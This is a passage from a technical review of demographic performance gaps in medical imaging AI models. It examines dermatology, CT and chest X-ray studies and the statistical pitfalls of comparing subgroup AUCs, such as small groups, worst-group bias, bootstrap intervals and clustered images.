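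These results are encouraging, but each comparison uses only five test sets, too few to detect a moderate gap reliably. When the researchers retrained their original network with the better methods, the sex gap for Alzheimer's was no longer significant (P = 0.086). But Cohen's f, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, fell only from 1.13 to 0.69, still above the conventional threshold of 0.4 for a large effect. For schizophrenia, the retrained network's pooled AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.762, so levelling down may explain part of the improvement there.

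In the heart-failure study, patients aged 65 to 80 had the lowest AUC, although they were the largest age group in the test set. Their AUC was 0.174 lower than that of the youngest patients, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors, judging by the confidence intervals. This would be fairly good evidence of a real difference if Shu and colleagues had planned only this comparison, but it is the largest of several gaps, so the evidence is weaker.

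Adding patient data raised the AUC for ages 65 to 80, the worst group, from 0.557 to 0.656, but the age gap still grew, to 0.193. Shu and colleagues write that their combined model reduced the largest demographic AUC gap by up to 83%, which appears to refer to race. The gap between Black and White patients was 0.130 with augmentation alone and 0.024 after adding patient data. Part of that reduction came from a drop in the AUC for Black patients, from 0.777 to 0.712. The test set had only 50 Black patients, so the drop could easily be chance.

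The largest study of age, *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 models for detecting pancreatic tumours on 85,355 CT scans from six collections. Each model outlines any suspected tumour, and a scan counts as positive if the outlined volume exceeds a fixed size, so each scan gets a yes or no instead of a score. The AUC of a yes-or-no result is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the AUCs published for each group match that average. They therefore measure performance at one threshold rather than how well each model ranks scans across all thresholds.

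Some of the most striking results come from very small groups. In one US collection, the model MedNeXt had an AUC of 0.50 among patients aged 20 or younger because it found none of their tumours, while the model nnU-Net had an AUC of 0.955. Every model's sensitivity in this group was 0%, 50% or 100%, and the published figures are consistent with a group of only two scans with a tumour and 22 without.

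The same problem affects the results by race in a second US collection. Eight of the 12 models found no tumours in Black patients, and Chen and colleagues call the racial disparities "severe and systemic". But the figures suggest that these results are based on only two scans with tumours from Black patients and one from a Pacific Islander, which is far too few to show that a model works badly for either group or to explain why.

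The results for ages 20 to 40 are more informative, since they include about 96 scans with tumours. MedNeXt's AUC was 0.707 in this band, 0.744 at ages 40 to 60 and 0.758 at ages 60 to 80. Seven of the 12 models did worst in the youngest of these three bands, so the weakness seems modest and depends on the model.

Chen and colleagues rely mainly on the F1 score, which makes the gap between age groups look larger than AUC does. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. A model called U-Net had an F1 score of 0.41 for ages 20–40 and 0.84 for ages 60–80, but its AUC rose only from 0.638 to 0.706. The published figures imply that about 20% of scans in the younger group showed a tumour, compared with 86% in the older group, and F1 rises with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

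### Skin type

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the DDI image set to test whether skin cancer models work on dark skin. The study evaluated three models. The training images for ModelDerm came from White and Asian patients, while those for DeepDerm and a network trained on HAM10000 came mostly from White patients.

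| Model | Original test | DDI, pooled | Types I–II | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 (0.51–0.61) | 0.61 (0.50–0.71) | 0.50 (0.41–0.58) |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 (0.62–0.71) | 0.72 (0.63–0.79) | 0.57 (0.48–0.67) |

The intervals for the two skin-type bands come from *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, an earlier version of the study with the same numbers of light-skin and dark-skin images. All three models did worse on dark skin, but only the HAM10000 network's difference is larger than two standard errors. The models were tested on the same 97 malignant images in these two bands, so their results are not independent. For every model, the drop in performance from the original test to DDI is larger than the difference between skin types, and even on light skin the models did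 much worse on DDI than in the original tests.

Later studies found different weak groups by skin type. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher for types I–III than for types IV–VI. But in the October 2026 audit by Franco and colleagues, PanDerm did worst on types III–IV rather than on the darkest skin.

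Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, also found that neither lighter nor darker skin consistently had the worse results. They tested four other encoders on DDI, each with a simple classifier on top, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The gap between the best and worst skin tone bands was 0.10 to 0.18. An encoder trained on skin cancer images did worst on the lightest skin, and one trained on general photographs did worst on the darkest.

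How Daneshjou and colleagues built DDI may help explain PanDerm's low AUC on types III–IV. For each lesion on dark skin (types V–VI), they looked for one on light skin (types I–II) with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and a similar age. They didn't match the images of types III–IV, which they describe as a convenience sample. About 31% of the type III–IV lesions are malignant, compared with 23–24% in the other two groups, and these lesions may be harder to classify. It is therefore fairer to compare types I–II with types V–VI, where PanDerm's AUC was only 0.047 lower on dark skin.

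### Few dark-skin images and uncertain skin types

Each of Franco and colleagues' test sets has only about ten malignant images of types V–VI. With so few, an AUC of 0.81, like PanDerm's, has a standard error of about 0.09 by a standard approximation, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.98. Averaging over five test sets reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but all five draw on the same 48 malignant images of types V–VI. Even a test on every DDI image of these types would leave a margin of about ±0.08. PanDerm's AUCs on types III–IV and V–VI differ by only 0.052, which is too little to say with confidence which band is worse.

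Kunwor and colleagues had 55 to 77 test images per band. Their confidence interval for the cancer-trained encoder's gap runs from 0.03 to 0.28, so the true gap could be trivial or very large. Other tests are smaller. For example, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* evaluated skin diagnosis apps on 102 DDI images in total.

The skin-type labels add further uncertainty. DDI's labels are probably as good as Fitzpatrick labels get, because the two dermatologists could use notes from in-person visits as well as photographs. Daneshjou and colleagues found disagreements with those notes in less than 1% of the data. But *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites work that questions the validity and repeatability of the Fitzpatrick scale itself.

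When annotators have only a photograph, they put many images in the wrong band, which usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a model's AUC is 0.60 on dark skin, 0.80 on lighter skin and 0.70 for pairs with one image of each. If a third of the images labelled V–VI actually show lighter skin, then 4/9 of the pairs in that band are both dark, 4/9 are mixed and 1/9 are both lighter. The measured AUC is

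$$\tfrac{4}{9} \times 0.60 + \tfrac{4}{9} \times 0.70 + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.80 \approx 0.67.$$

The label errors would hide a third of the shortfall.

### Too few training images

Researchers commonly propose four causes of a low subgroup AUC: too few training images from the group, noisy labels, harder cases and different equipment. Groups usually differ in several of these at once, so comparing their AUCs cannot separate the effects. To isolate one cause, a study has to change it or match the groups on the others.

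Larrazabal and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that too few images can lower a group's AUC, because they varied the mix of sexes while keeping the number of cases of each disease equal. It also suggests that the benefit of more images levels off, since neither sex gained significantly once it made up half the data.

Daneshjou and colleagues changed the training data too. They fine-tuned two of their models, meaning that they trained them further, on DDI images:

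| Model | Types I–II, before | Types I–II, after | Types V–VI, before | Types V–VI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning on DDI images closed the gap by raising the AUC on dark skin without lowering it on light skin. This is strong evidence that these lesions are not inherently harder to classify on dark skin. But it doesn't prove that a shortage of dark-skin training images caused the gap, because the DDI images also provided biopsy-confirmed labels, uncommon diseases and photographs from the same clinics as the test images. To isolate the effect of skin type, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on light-skin DDI images and another on the same number of dark-skin ones.

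A shortage of images is a poor explanation for some other weak groups. The weak age groups in the brain-scan data were not the smallest, and the 65–80 band was the largest in the heart-failure test set. In *BenchX*, adding artificial tumours to MedNeXt's training data raised its AUC from 0.707 to 0.768 at ages 20 to 40 and from 0.758 to 0.864 at ages 60 to 80, so the gap between the two groups widened from 0.051 to 0.096.

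### Noisy labels

Many skin datasets use labels from dermatologists who saw only a photograph. If the dermatologists miss more cancers on dark skin, a model trained on their labels will learn to miss those cancers too. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge the DDI images and took the majority view. Among common diseases, the dermatologists' sensitivity was 0.93 on skin types I–II and 0.62 on types V–VI (P = 0.0096).

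Across all diseases, the figures were 0.72 and 0.59. Daneshjou and colleagues give a P value below 0.00001 for this difference. That can't be right if they compared the majority verdicts on 49 and 48 malignant images, because the difference would then be about six cancers. The result for common diseases is more convincing.

Noisy labels are probably not the main cause of the gap in DDI. Biopsies confirmed every malignant image in HAM10000, yet the network trained on it had the largest gap of the three. Every DDI lesion was also biopsied, so errors in the test labels can't explain much either.

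Test labels are a bigger concern in the other studies. Shu and colleagues took the type of heart failure from hospital diagnosis codes and recommend repeating the study with ultrasound results. If the codes are less accurate for patients aged 65 to 80, that group's AUC would be too low even for a perfect model. In *BenchX*, two AI models checked each scan in collections without expert outlines, and radiologists reviewed the scans on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of about 5% of the rest. A tumour that both models missed would usually count as no tumour, so the AUC could be too high for a group whose tumours are hard for AI to see.

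### Harder cases

DDI's lightest and darkest bands were matched on diagnosis, so differences in disease mix are unlikely to explain the gap between them. Disease mix does affect the overall AUC. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed uncommon diseases, the pooled AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 for ModelDerm, from 0.56 to 0.64 for DeepDerm and from 0.67 to 0.71 for the HAM10000 network. The gap between light and dark skin remained for DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network but disappeared for ModelDerm, whose AUCs for the two groups were 0.68 and 0.70 in the earlier version.

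Kunwor and colleagues argue that unfamiliar diseases reduce accuracy more than skin tone does. Their cancer-trained encoder had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on familiar cancer images, but 0.21 on SCIN, a set of 6,517 photographs that mostly show rashes, infections and other non-tumour conditions. They compare this drop with the skin-tone gap of 0.14 on DDI. The comparison is shaky because the tasks have eight, seven and two classes, so random guessing gives a different accuracy in each.

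Kunwor and colleagues' other test is more convincing. For each image, they checked how many of the ten most similar images, according to the encoder, showed the same condition. The cancer-trained encoder beat chance by 42 percentage points on familiar images but by only 6 on SCIN. This is good evidence that the encoder handles unfamiliar diseases badly, but it doesn't show how skin tone affects the diagnosis of those diseases. They say that answering this would take a dataset with both skin tone and condition labelled consistently.

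Chen and colleagues suggest that the pancreas is smaller in young patients and its tumours are harder to tell from nearby tissue. That is plausible, but they didn't match younger and older patients by tumour size, so they can't separate this effect from the other causes.

### Different equipment

*BenchX* gives the clearest sign that the way a scan is taken affects how well models detect tumours. Radiologists often inject a dye that makes tumours stand out on CT, and scan once it has reached the veins. In a collection from northern California, MedNeXt had an AUC of 0.814 on these scans but 0.562 on scans without dye, where no model exceeded 0.58. MedNeXt classified very few of the scans without dye as positive, so a different threshold might have caught some of the tumours it missed.

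Chen and colleagues report AUCs separately by age, race and scan type, so their results can't show whether some groups had low AUCs because more of their scans were taken without dye. They could test this by comparing age groups within a single scan type.

In DDI, equipment is an unlikely cause. The clinics took all the photographs from about six inches away, typically with their own smartphones. Because phone cameras improve over time, Daneshjou and colleagues also looked for light-skin matches from the same three-year period. They found no significant difference in photo quality between the lightest and darkest bands.

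### Disease that is commoner in one sex

A fifth possible cause is that a disease is more common in one group in the training data, so the model learns to use group membership to predict disease. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* tested this for photoacoustic imaging, which uses light pulses and ultrasound to show blood vessels. In different training sets, disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or present only in men. The models became biased, although the whole test pool had only 40 people.

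Larrazabal and colleagues ruled this cause out by using equal numbers of cases for men and women, but it may well have affected the heart-failure model, since women made up far more of the HFpEF patients. At a shared threshold of 0.5, that model's sensitivity was 0.78 for women and 0.47 for men, while its specificity was 0.42 for women and 0.63 for men. A model that tends to classify women as HFpEF and men as HFrEF would produce this pattern. Shu and colleagues could check this by retraining the model with the same proportion of each form in both sexes.

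## How often subgroup gaps exceed chance

Even if a model works equally well for two patient groups, their measured AUCs will almost always differ, because each is estimated from a limited sample of patients. A low subgroup AUC is evidence that the model performs worse on that group only if chance would rarely produce one that low.

### The standard error of an AUC

The standard error measures how much an AUC would typically vary if someone repeated the test on new patients of the same kind. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula that researchers still use. For an AUC of $A$ from $m$ diseased and $n$ healthy images,

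$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random diseased images both score higher than one random healthy image, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random diseased image scores higher than two random healthy ones. The formula includes them because pairs that share an image are not independent. A diseased image with an unusually low score is ranked below the healthy image in many of its pairs.

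An evaluator can estimate $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ by counting in the data or use the approximations $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$, which are exact if both sets of scores follow exponential distributions. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 CT scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-step scale. The AUC was 0.893. Counting gave a standard error of 0.032, and the approximations give 0.033.

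For an AUC of 0.85 from 30 diseased and 300 healthy images, the three parts of the numerator are 0.13, 0.48 and 17.5. The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{18.1/9{,}000}$, or 0.045, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.94. Doubling the diseased images to 60 lowers the standard error to 0.032, while doubling the healthy images to 600 instead barely changes it.

The formula fails when a model ranks every pair in a group correctly, because an AUC of 1 gives a standard error of zero however few images the group has. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) had a similar problem with DeLong's method, another common way to calculate the interval, in *meval*, their software toolbox for testing medical imaging models by subgroup. *meval* switches to a third method for groups with perfect separation or with 50 images or fewer.

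### Why the worst of several groups looks too weak

Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.85 in four groups, each with 30 diseased and 300 healthy images. The standard error of each group's measured AUC is then about 0.045. The lowest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected worst-group AUC is 0.85 − 1.03 × 0.045, or about 0.80. The highest measured AUC is on average too high by the same amount, so the expected AUC gap is about 0.09 although the true gap is zero.

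The table repeats this calculation for other group sizes and numbers of groups, always with a true AUC of 0.85 in every group:

| Diseased and healthy images per group | Standard error | Worst of 2 groups | Worst of 4 | Worst of 10 | AUC gap, 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 0.078 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 30 and 300 | 0.045 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
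| 1,000 and 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

Real groups differ in size, and the smallest tends to have either the lowest or the highest AUC. If three groups were the size used in the bottom row and one were the size used in the top row, the small group would have the lowest AUC in about 47% of tests and the highest in another 47%.

The bias mostly disappears when one group is much worse than the others. If the true AUCs were 0.70 in one group and 0.85 in the other three, with 30 diseased and 300 healthy images in each, the weak group would have the lowest measured AUC about 96% of the time, and its measured AUC would be right on average. Because the size of the bias depends on the unknown true AUCs, no fixed correction works in every case. Using half of the test patients to find the worst group and the other half to calculate its AUC removes the bias but widens the confidence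 interval.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that chance inflates all six measures of disparity they examined, including the gap and the variance. In their simulations, they divided about 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and the inflation grew with the number of groups. A model can therefore look more unequal by age than by sex just because there are more age bands than sexes. They warn that developers may then try to fix a gap that doesn't exist and make the model worse for everyone.

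For the variance, the inflation has a known size. On average, the variance of the measured values equals the variance of the true values plus the average squared standard error. The correction is to subtract the second part:

$$\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g \in G}\left(\mathrm{AUC}_g - \overline{\mathrm{AUC}}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\mathrm{SE}_g^2.$$

If four groups have AUCs of 0.80, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.90, the variance is 0.0017. With a standard error of 0.045 in each group, the average squared standard error is 0.0020. Subtracting this from the variance gives a slightly negative corrected variance, which Lum and colleagues would set to zero. The gap of 0.10 is therefore no larger than expected by chance. With 100 diseased and 1,000 healthy images in each group, the same AUCs would give a corrected variance of 0.0011, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.034 between the true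 AUCs.

### Why ordinary bootstrap intervals fail

The bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval, can fail completely for measures of disparity. The evaluator draws people from the test data at random with replacement, recalculates the measure, repeats this many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Lum and colleagues simulated a model that was 80% accurate in each of 100 groups of 50 people, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for that variance never contained zero, even with the corrected estimate. The measured accuracies already differ by chance, and the resampling used to compute the interval adds more random variation.

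Subtracting both rounds fixed the problem, and the intervals then contained the true value 99.7% of the time. When the groups did differ, the intervals contained it 95% of the time, compared with 68% with the single correction and 15% with none.

The correction also changed the result on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The ordinary intervals showed clear differences in sensitivity between races and between age groups, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero for both.

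Worst-group AUC has the same problem. The procedure described earlier, which resamples the test patients and finds the minimum again each time, accounts for changes in which group has the lowest AUC. But its interval will be too low when several groups have similar AUCs, so it is safer to publish that interval alongside an ordinary one for each group.

### Several images of one patient

Hanley and McNeil's formula assumes that every image comes from a different person. The MIMIC-CXR test set that Lotfinia and colleagues used has 44,636 chest X-rays from 11,179 patients, or about four each. X-rays of the same person tend to look alike, so a model that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the others. Four X-rays of one patient therefore carry less information than four from different patients.

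Nancy Obuchowski extended the standard error of an AUC to clustered data, such as several images from the same patient, in 1997, and *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* documents code for her method. Lotfinia and colleagues used resampling instead. In each of 1,000 rounds, they sampled patients with replacement, drawing as many as the test set contains, and included all the images of each patient drawn.

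They then had to work out how large a gap luck would produce if the groups were equal. For this they recentred the results, which means subtracting each group's AUC on the full test set from its AUC in each round. Suppose the AUC is 0.85 for men and 0.80 for women, a gap of 0.05, and in one round the two values are 0.83 and 0.81. The men's AUC fell by 0.02 and the women's rose by 0.01, so luck moved the two groups 0.03 relative to each other. In general, the recentred gap in round $b$ is

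$$\Delta^{\circ}_b = \max_{g}\left(\mathrm{AUC}^{*}_{g,b} - \mathrm{AUC}_g\right) - \min_{g}\left(\mathrm{AUC}^{*}_{g,b} - \mathrm{AUC}_g\right),$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}^{*}_{g,b}$ is the group's AUC in that round. The average over all rounds is the gap expected by chance. The p value is the share of rounds in which the recentred gap is at least as large as the real one, with 1 added to both counts so that it can never be zero. Since they ran hundreds of tests, Lotfinia and colleagues also applied a correction that aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the significant results.

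To check the method, they shuffled the recorded race among patients 100 times, so that any remaining difference between "races" was pure chance. They tested models from two encoders for 13 findings after each shuffle. A sound test should give a p value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. These are the actual shares, along with those from a test that treats every image as a separate patient:

| Measure | Resampling patients | Counting images |
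|---|---|---|
| AUC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| FPR | 5.2% | 52.0% |

Counting images would have produced a "significant" difference in false positives between meaningless groups about half the time. For AUC, the false alarm rate was lower, at 13%, but still more than double what it should be.

### Baseline gaps in MEDFAIR

Zong and colleagues built the MEDFAIR benchmark mainly to compare methods for reducing bias, but they began by measuring AUC gaps under standard training. Their ten public datasets range from fewer than 200 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. For each combination of dataset and attribute, they averaged the results of three ResNet-18 training runs. They usually held out a tenth of the images for testing, or a fifth for three-dimensional scans.

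They published gaps for 18 combinations from nine of the datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Any finding on a chest X-ray | 0.024 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| CheXpert | Any finding on a chest X-ray | 0.001 | 0.108 | 0.002 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Malignant skin condition | | | 0.037 |
| HAM10000 | Malignant skin lesion | 0.035 | 0.167 | |
| OL3I | Future heart disease, from abdominal CT | 0.093 | 0.093 | |
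| ADNI 1.5T | Alzheimer's disease, from brain MRI | 0.187 | 0.047 | |
| PAPILA | Glaucoma, from retinal photographs | 0.033 | 0.253 | |
| OCT | Macular degeneration, from retinal scans | | 0.007 | |
| COVID-CT-MD | Covid-19, from lung CT | 0.001 | 0.087 | |

The gap exceeds 0.01 in 13 of the 18 combinations and 0.05 in eight. Zong and colleagues conclude that bias "widely exists" in models trained in the standard way.

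The table supports only part of that conclusion. An AUC gap can't be negative, so every entry would be above zero even if all the models worked equally well for everyone. Zong and colleagues tested for significant differences between training methods, but not between patient groups. The spread between their three runs can't replace a confidence interval either.

The PAPILA dataset has 420 images, and Zong and colleagues held out a fifth of them for testing. Going by their statistics, the test set has about 36 images from people under 60, and about three of those show glaucoma. The difference in AUC between the two age groups then has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so chance could easily explain the largest gap in the table.

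The age gap on CheXpert is much harder to explain by chance. Even the smallest age band, patients under 20, should have about 140 test X-rays with a finding and 38 without. The standard error is therefore about 0.03, while the gap is 0.108. Repeated images of the same patients raise the standard error somewhat, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

The gap of 0.187 by sex for Alzheimer's disease is doubtful for a different reason. The table it comes from has at least one wrong number in the row for another version of the model. That row lists a worst-group AUC of 0.785 and a gap of 0.249, which would give the better-served sex an AUC of 1.03, above the maximum of 1.

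### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

Lotfinia and colleagues tested 133 models on 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Nine encoders and 13 findings gave 117 chest X-ray models, and the other 16 models were for skin and retinal images. They tested the chest X-ray models on patients from all hospitals together and then compared patients within the same hospital. The table shows how many of the 117 models had a significant AUC difference:

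| Attribute | All hospitals together | Average difference within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 40 | 0 |
| Sex | 28 | 0 |
| Age | 101 | 64 |
| Insurance | 65 | 59 |

The drop for race from 40 to 0 suggests that part of the pooled difference was a difference between hospitals. Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race. All 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients came from MIMIC-CXR, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from CheXpert. If a model performs worse on one hospital's X-rays, the racial groups treated mostly at that hospital will have lower AUCs, even if race makes no difference within that hospital.

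But splitting the data by hospital also makes each group smaller, so a real difference becomes harder to detect. The median results for race suggest that both things happened:

| Test patients | AUC gap by race | Gap expected by chance | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals | 0.059 | 0.035 | |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.082 |
| CheXpert | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.065 |

The last column is the gap at which a single test would give a p value of about 0.05, before correcting for the number of tests. In CheXpert, the gap was almost exactly the size expected by chance. In MIMIC-CXR, the gap was as large as it was over both hospitals combined, but the gap expected by chance was different. A modest racial difference in AUC could therefore exist in MIMIC-CXR. Having 117 models doesn't settle this, because they were all tested on the same patients and an unrepresentative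 sample would affect them all.

The test may also miss some differences because it compares only the highest and lowest AUCs, so one small group with a very uncertain AUC increases the gap needed for significance across all groups. Suppose two large groups have standard errors of 0.01 and true AUCs 0.04 apart. A direct comparison would probably detect that difference, but adding a small group with a standard error of 0.05 raises the required gap to about 0.1. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox instead tests each group against a set of patients outside it and corrects for the number of groups, which is a better way to find out whether a particular group does worse.

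The results for sex are more informative because the groups are larger. The average gap within hospitals needed to reach only about 0.035 to be significant, and none did. When the five datasets were tested separately, significant differences appeared only in PadChest, a Spanish dataset, for eight of 54 models. Seven of these models detect an enlarged heart, and their AUCs were 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women.

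Age shows the clearest real difference in AUC, since 64 models still had an age gap within hospitals. This agrees with MEDFAIR, which found the largest gap for age on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

Age may explain the apparent differences in AUC between insurance groups. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays from people on Medicare, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age within each hospital, no insurance difference in AUC was significant. However, these groups were so small that a gap had to reach about 0.11 to be significant, so some difference may remain.

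### Significant differences in false positives

At a shared threshold, 107 of the same 117 models had significantly different false-positive rates across races among MIMIC-CXR patients, and 54 did among CheXpert patients. The median gaps were 12 and 6 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding, respectively. A shift in one group's scores can cause such gaps without changing any group's AUC.

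In MIMIC-CXR, the race with the lowest FPR also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice the 29 expected if the two were unrelated. A low FPR therefore didn't mean that a group was better off. The racial differences in sensitivity were not significant in either hospital.

Sutariya and Petersen had found the same contrast in one chest X-ray model, using one image per patient from MIMIC-CXR. Specificity differed significantly between races, but AUC did not. Their test set had only about 35 X-rays without any finding for each race, so its AUCs were about as uncertain as the 0.85 from 30 diseased images in the first example. On its own, the lack of a significant difference in AUC is therefore weak evidence that the AUCs were equal.

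Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their tests on 299 more chest X-ray models, built from 22 encoders they had trained further and one with random weights. Again, no racial difference in AUC was significant within either hospital, but the difference in FPR was significant in 259 models in MIMIC-CXR and 140 in CheXpert. Training the encoder on equal numbers of X-rays from each race had no consistent effect. Even the encoder with random weights produced significant FPR differences for all 13 findings when they averaged over the two hospitals.

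Training encoders to match X-rays with their written reports often raised the worst-group AUC across races. The increase was significant in 36 of 52 comparisons with encoders trained on images alone, and in 40 of 52 comparisons with encoders trained on disease labels. The AUC gap did not change significantly in any of these comparisons, so AUC seems to have risen for most or all groups.

Two of the public encoders had been trained on many of the test X-rays, which could have affected the results. The training images of one, RAD-DINO, included 114,625 of the 125,992 chest X-rays in the test sets. Leaving out both encoders changed the results little, and none of the other 91 models had a significant racial difference in AUC within hospitals.

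### Skin and eye images

Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight skin-image models for AUC differences by skin type, sex and age, and eight retinal-image glaucoma models for differences by race, ethnicity, sex and age. None of the 56 differences was significant. But the median gap needed for significance was 0.074 for skin type, 0.077 for race and 0.097 for ethnicity, so the tests could easily have missed smaller differences.

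In Luo and colleagues' glaucoma data, the baseline model's AUC was 0.085 lower for Black patients than for Asian patients. Lotfinia and colleagues used a different set of retinal images, with 422 Black and 244 Asian patients in the test set. A gap of 0.085 would barely have been significant in that test set before correction for multiple tests, so their result doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues' finding.

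### Nine earlier studies

Lotfinia and colleagues also examined 22 published studies that compared patient groups, choosing studies that covered different types of medical image. Nine gave enough data to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. One of the 34 AUC differences between patient groups was significant, compared with 36 of the 49 differences in sensitivity or FPR.

The significant AUC difference was between men and women in Zong and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR results. It was only 0.014, but with at least 17,743 images of each sex, chance would typically produce a gap of just 0.003. A significant difference can thus be too small to matter much. The gap between light and dark skin in DDI was far larger, at 0.15, but was not significant.

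The 1 in 34 figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because 20 of the 34 comparisons come from a single study of pancreatic cancer on CT. That study tested ten versions of a model on the same patients, by age and by sex, and its smallest age group had 75 cases. Six more comparisons come from the three skin cancer models that Daneshjou and colleagues tested on DDI, and only eight involve chest X-rays.

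It is also misleading to set 1 of 34 directly against 36 of 49, because the two figures come largely from different studies. Only two of the nine studies supplied both kinds of comparison:

| Study | Significant AUC differences | Significant differences in sensitivity or FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Glocker and colleagues, chest X-rays, by race | 0 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Daneshjou and colleagues, skin images, by skin type | 0 of 6 | 7 of 12 |

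The contrast holds in both, which is better evidence than the totals. Lotfinia and colleagues had to count images in this analysis because the studies didn't publish patient-level results. When they adjusted for repeated images, four of the eight differences in Glocker and colleagues' study remained significant.

Glocker and colleagues' AUCs for different races were within 0.02 of each other, and each group had more than 2,000 images, so any real differences are probably small. On DDI, the AUC gaps over all diseases were 0.09 to 0.15, but each group had fewer than 50 malignant images, so the real gaps could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

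Lotfinia and colleagues checked the method in simulations. When one group's true AUC was 0.10 lower than the others', the test typically detected the difference 71% of the time. When all groups had the same true AUC, it gave false alarms in up to 31% of cases if the scores had an unusual distribution. A more cautious version, which uses the largest standard error that any distribution of scores could produce, kept false alarms below 9% but typically detected the 0.10 difference only 37% of the time. With that version, none of the 34 AUC differences was significant.

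### Why a non-significant gap does not show equality

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the groups are too small. In *KAISEN*, a system for auditing clinical risk models, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out that the printed result looks the same in both cases. They created artificial patient data for 16 diseases and compared groups by 15 attributes, such as income and insurance. How often an attribute reached significance had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of its gap in error rates, and 0.78 with that gap divided by the smallest one the test could detect. Whether a gap is significant therefore depends partly on whether the groups are large enough to test.

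Lotfinia and colleagues measured how often their test detects a real difference. They shuffled race among the patients again, then added random noise to the smallest group's scores so that the models ranked its images less accurately. The test gave a p value below 0.05 25% of the time when the median AUC gap was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. Correcting for multiple tests would lower both figures.

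For very small groups, no result could be significant. Suppose a group has three diseased and two healthy images. A guessing model is equally likely to produce any of the ten possible orderings by disease status, and one of them is perfect, so it has a 10% chance of an AUC of 1. Even a perfect score therefore can't show at the usual 5% level that a model does better than guessing. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates a similar limit for the share of people in a group whom a model classifies as negative, and notes that below a certain group size, a test may be inconclusive however large the disparity looks.

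*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such groups "unresolved" instead of treating them as having no disparity. It also recommends publishing the raw differences with their confidence intervals, the size of each group and the smallest difference the test could have detected. If someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, it suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the hospital acts on the model's results. This advice seems right for worst-group AUC too, and it is another reason to list the groups left out of the minimum.

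Showing that two groups have nearly equal AUCs requires a different test, an equivalence test, which Lotfinia and colleagues recommend for future work. The evaluator chooses the largest acceptable difference in advance, say 0.03, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.03 and 0.03.

This takes far more patients than most studies have. Suppose both groups have a true AUC of 0.85, with ten healthy images for each diseased one and one image per patient. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, each group needs about 1,150 diseased patients for an 80% chance of passing the test with a 90% confidence interval. Detecting a true difference between 0.80 and 0.85 with the same probability takes about 420 per group. Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray test data include 552 Hispanic or Latino patients, counting those with and without each disease, which is far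 fewer than either test would need.

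## Equal AUCs with unequal missed diagnoses

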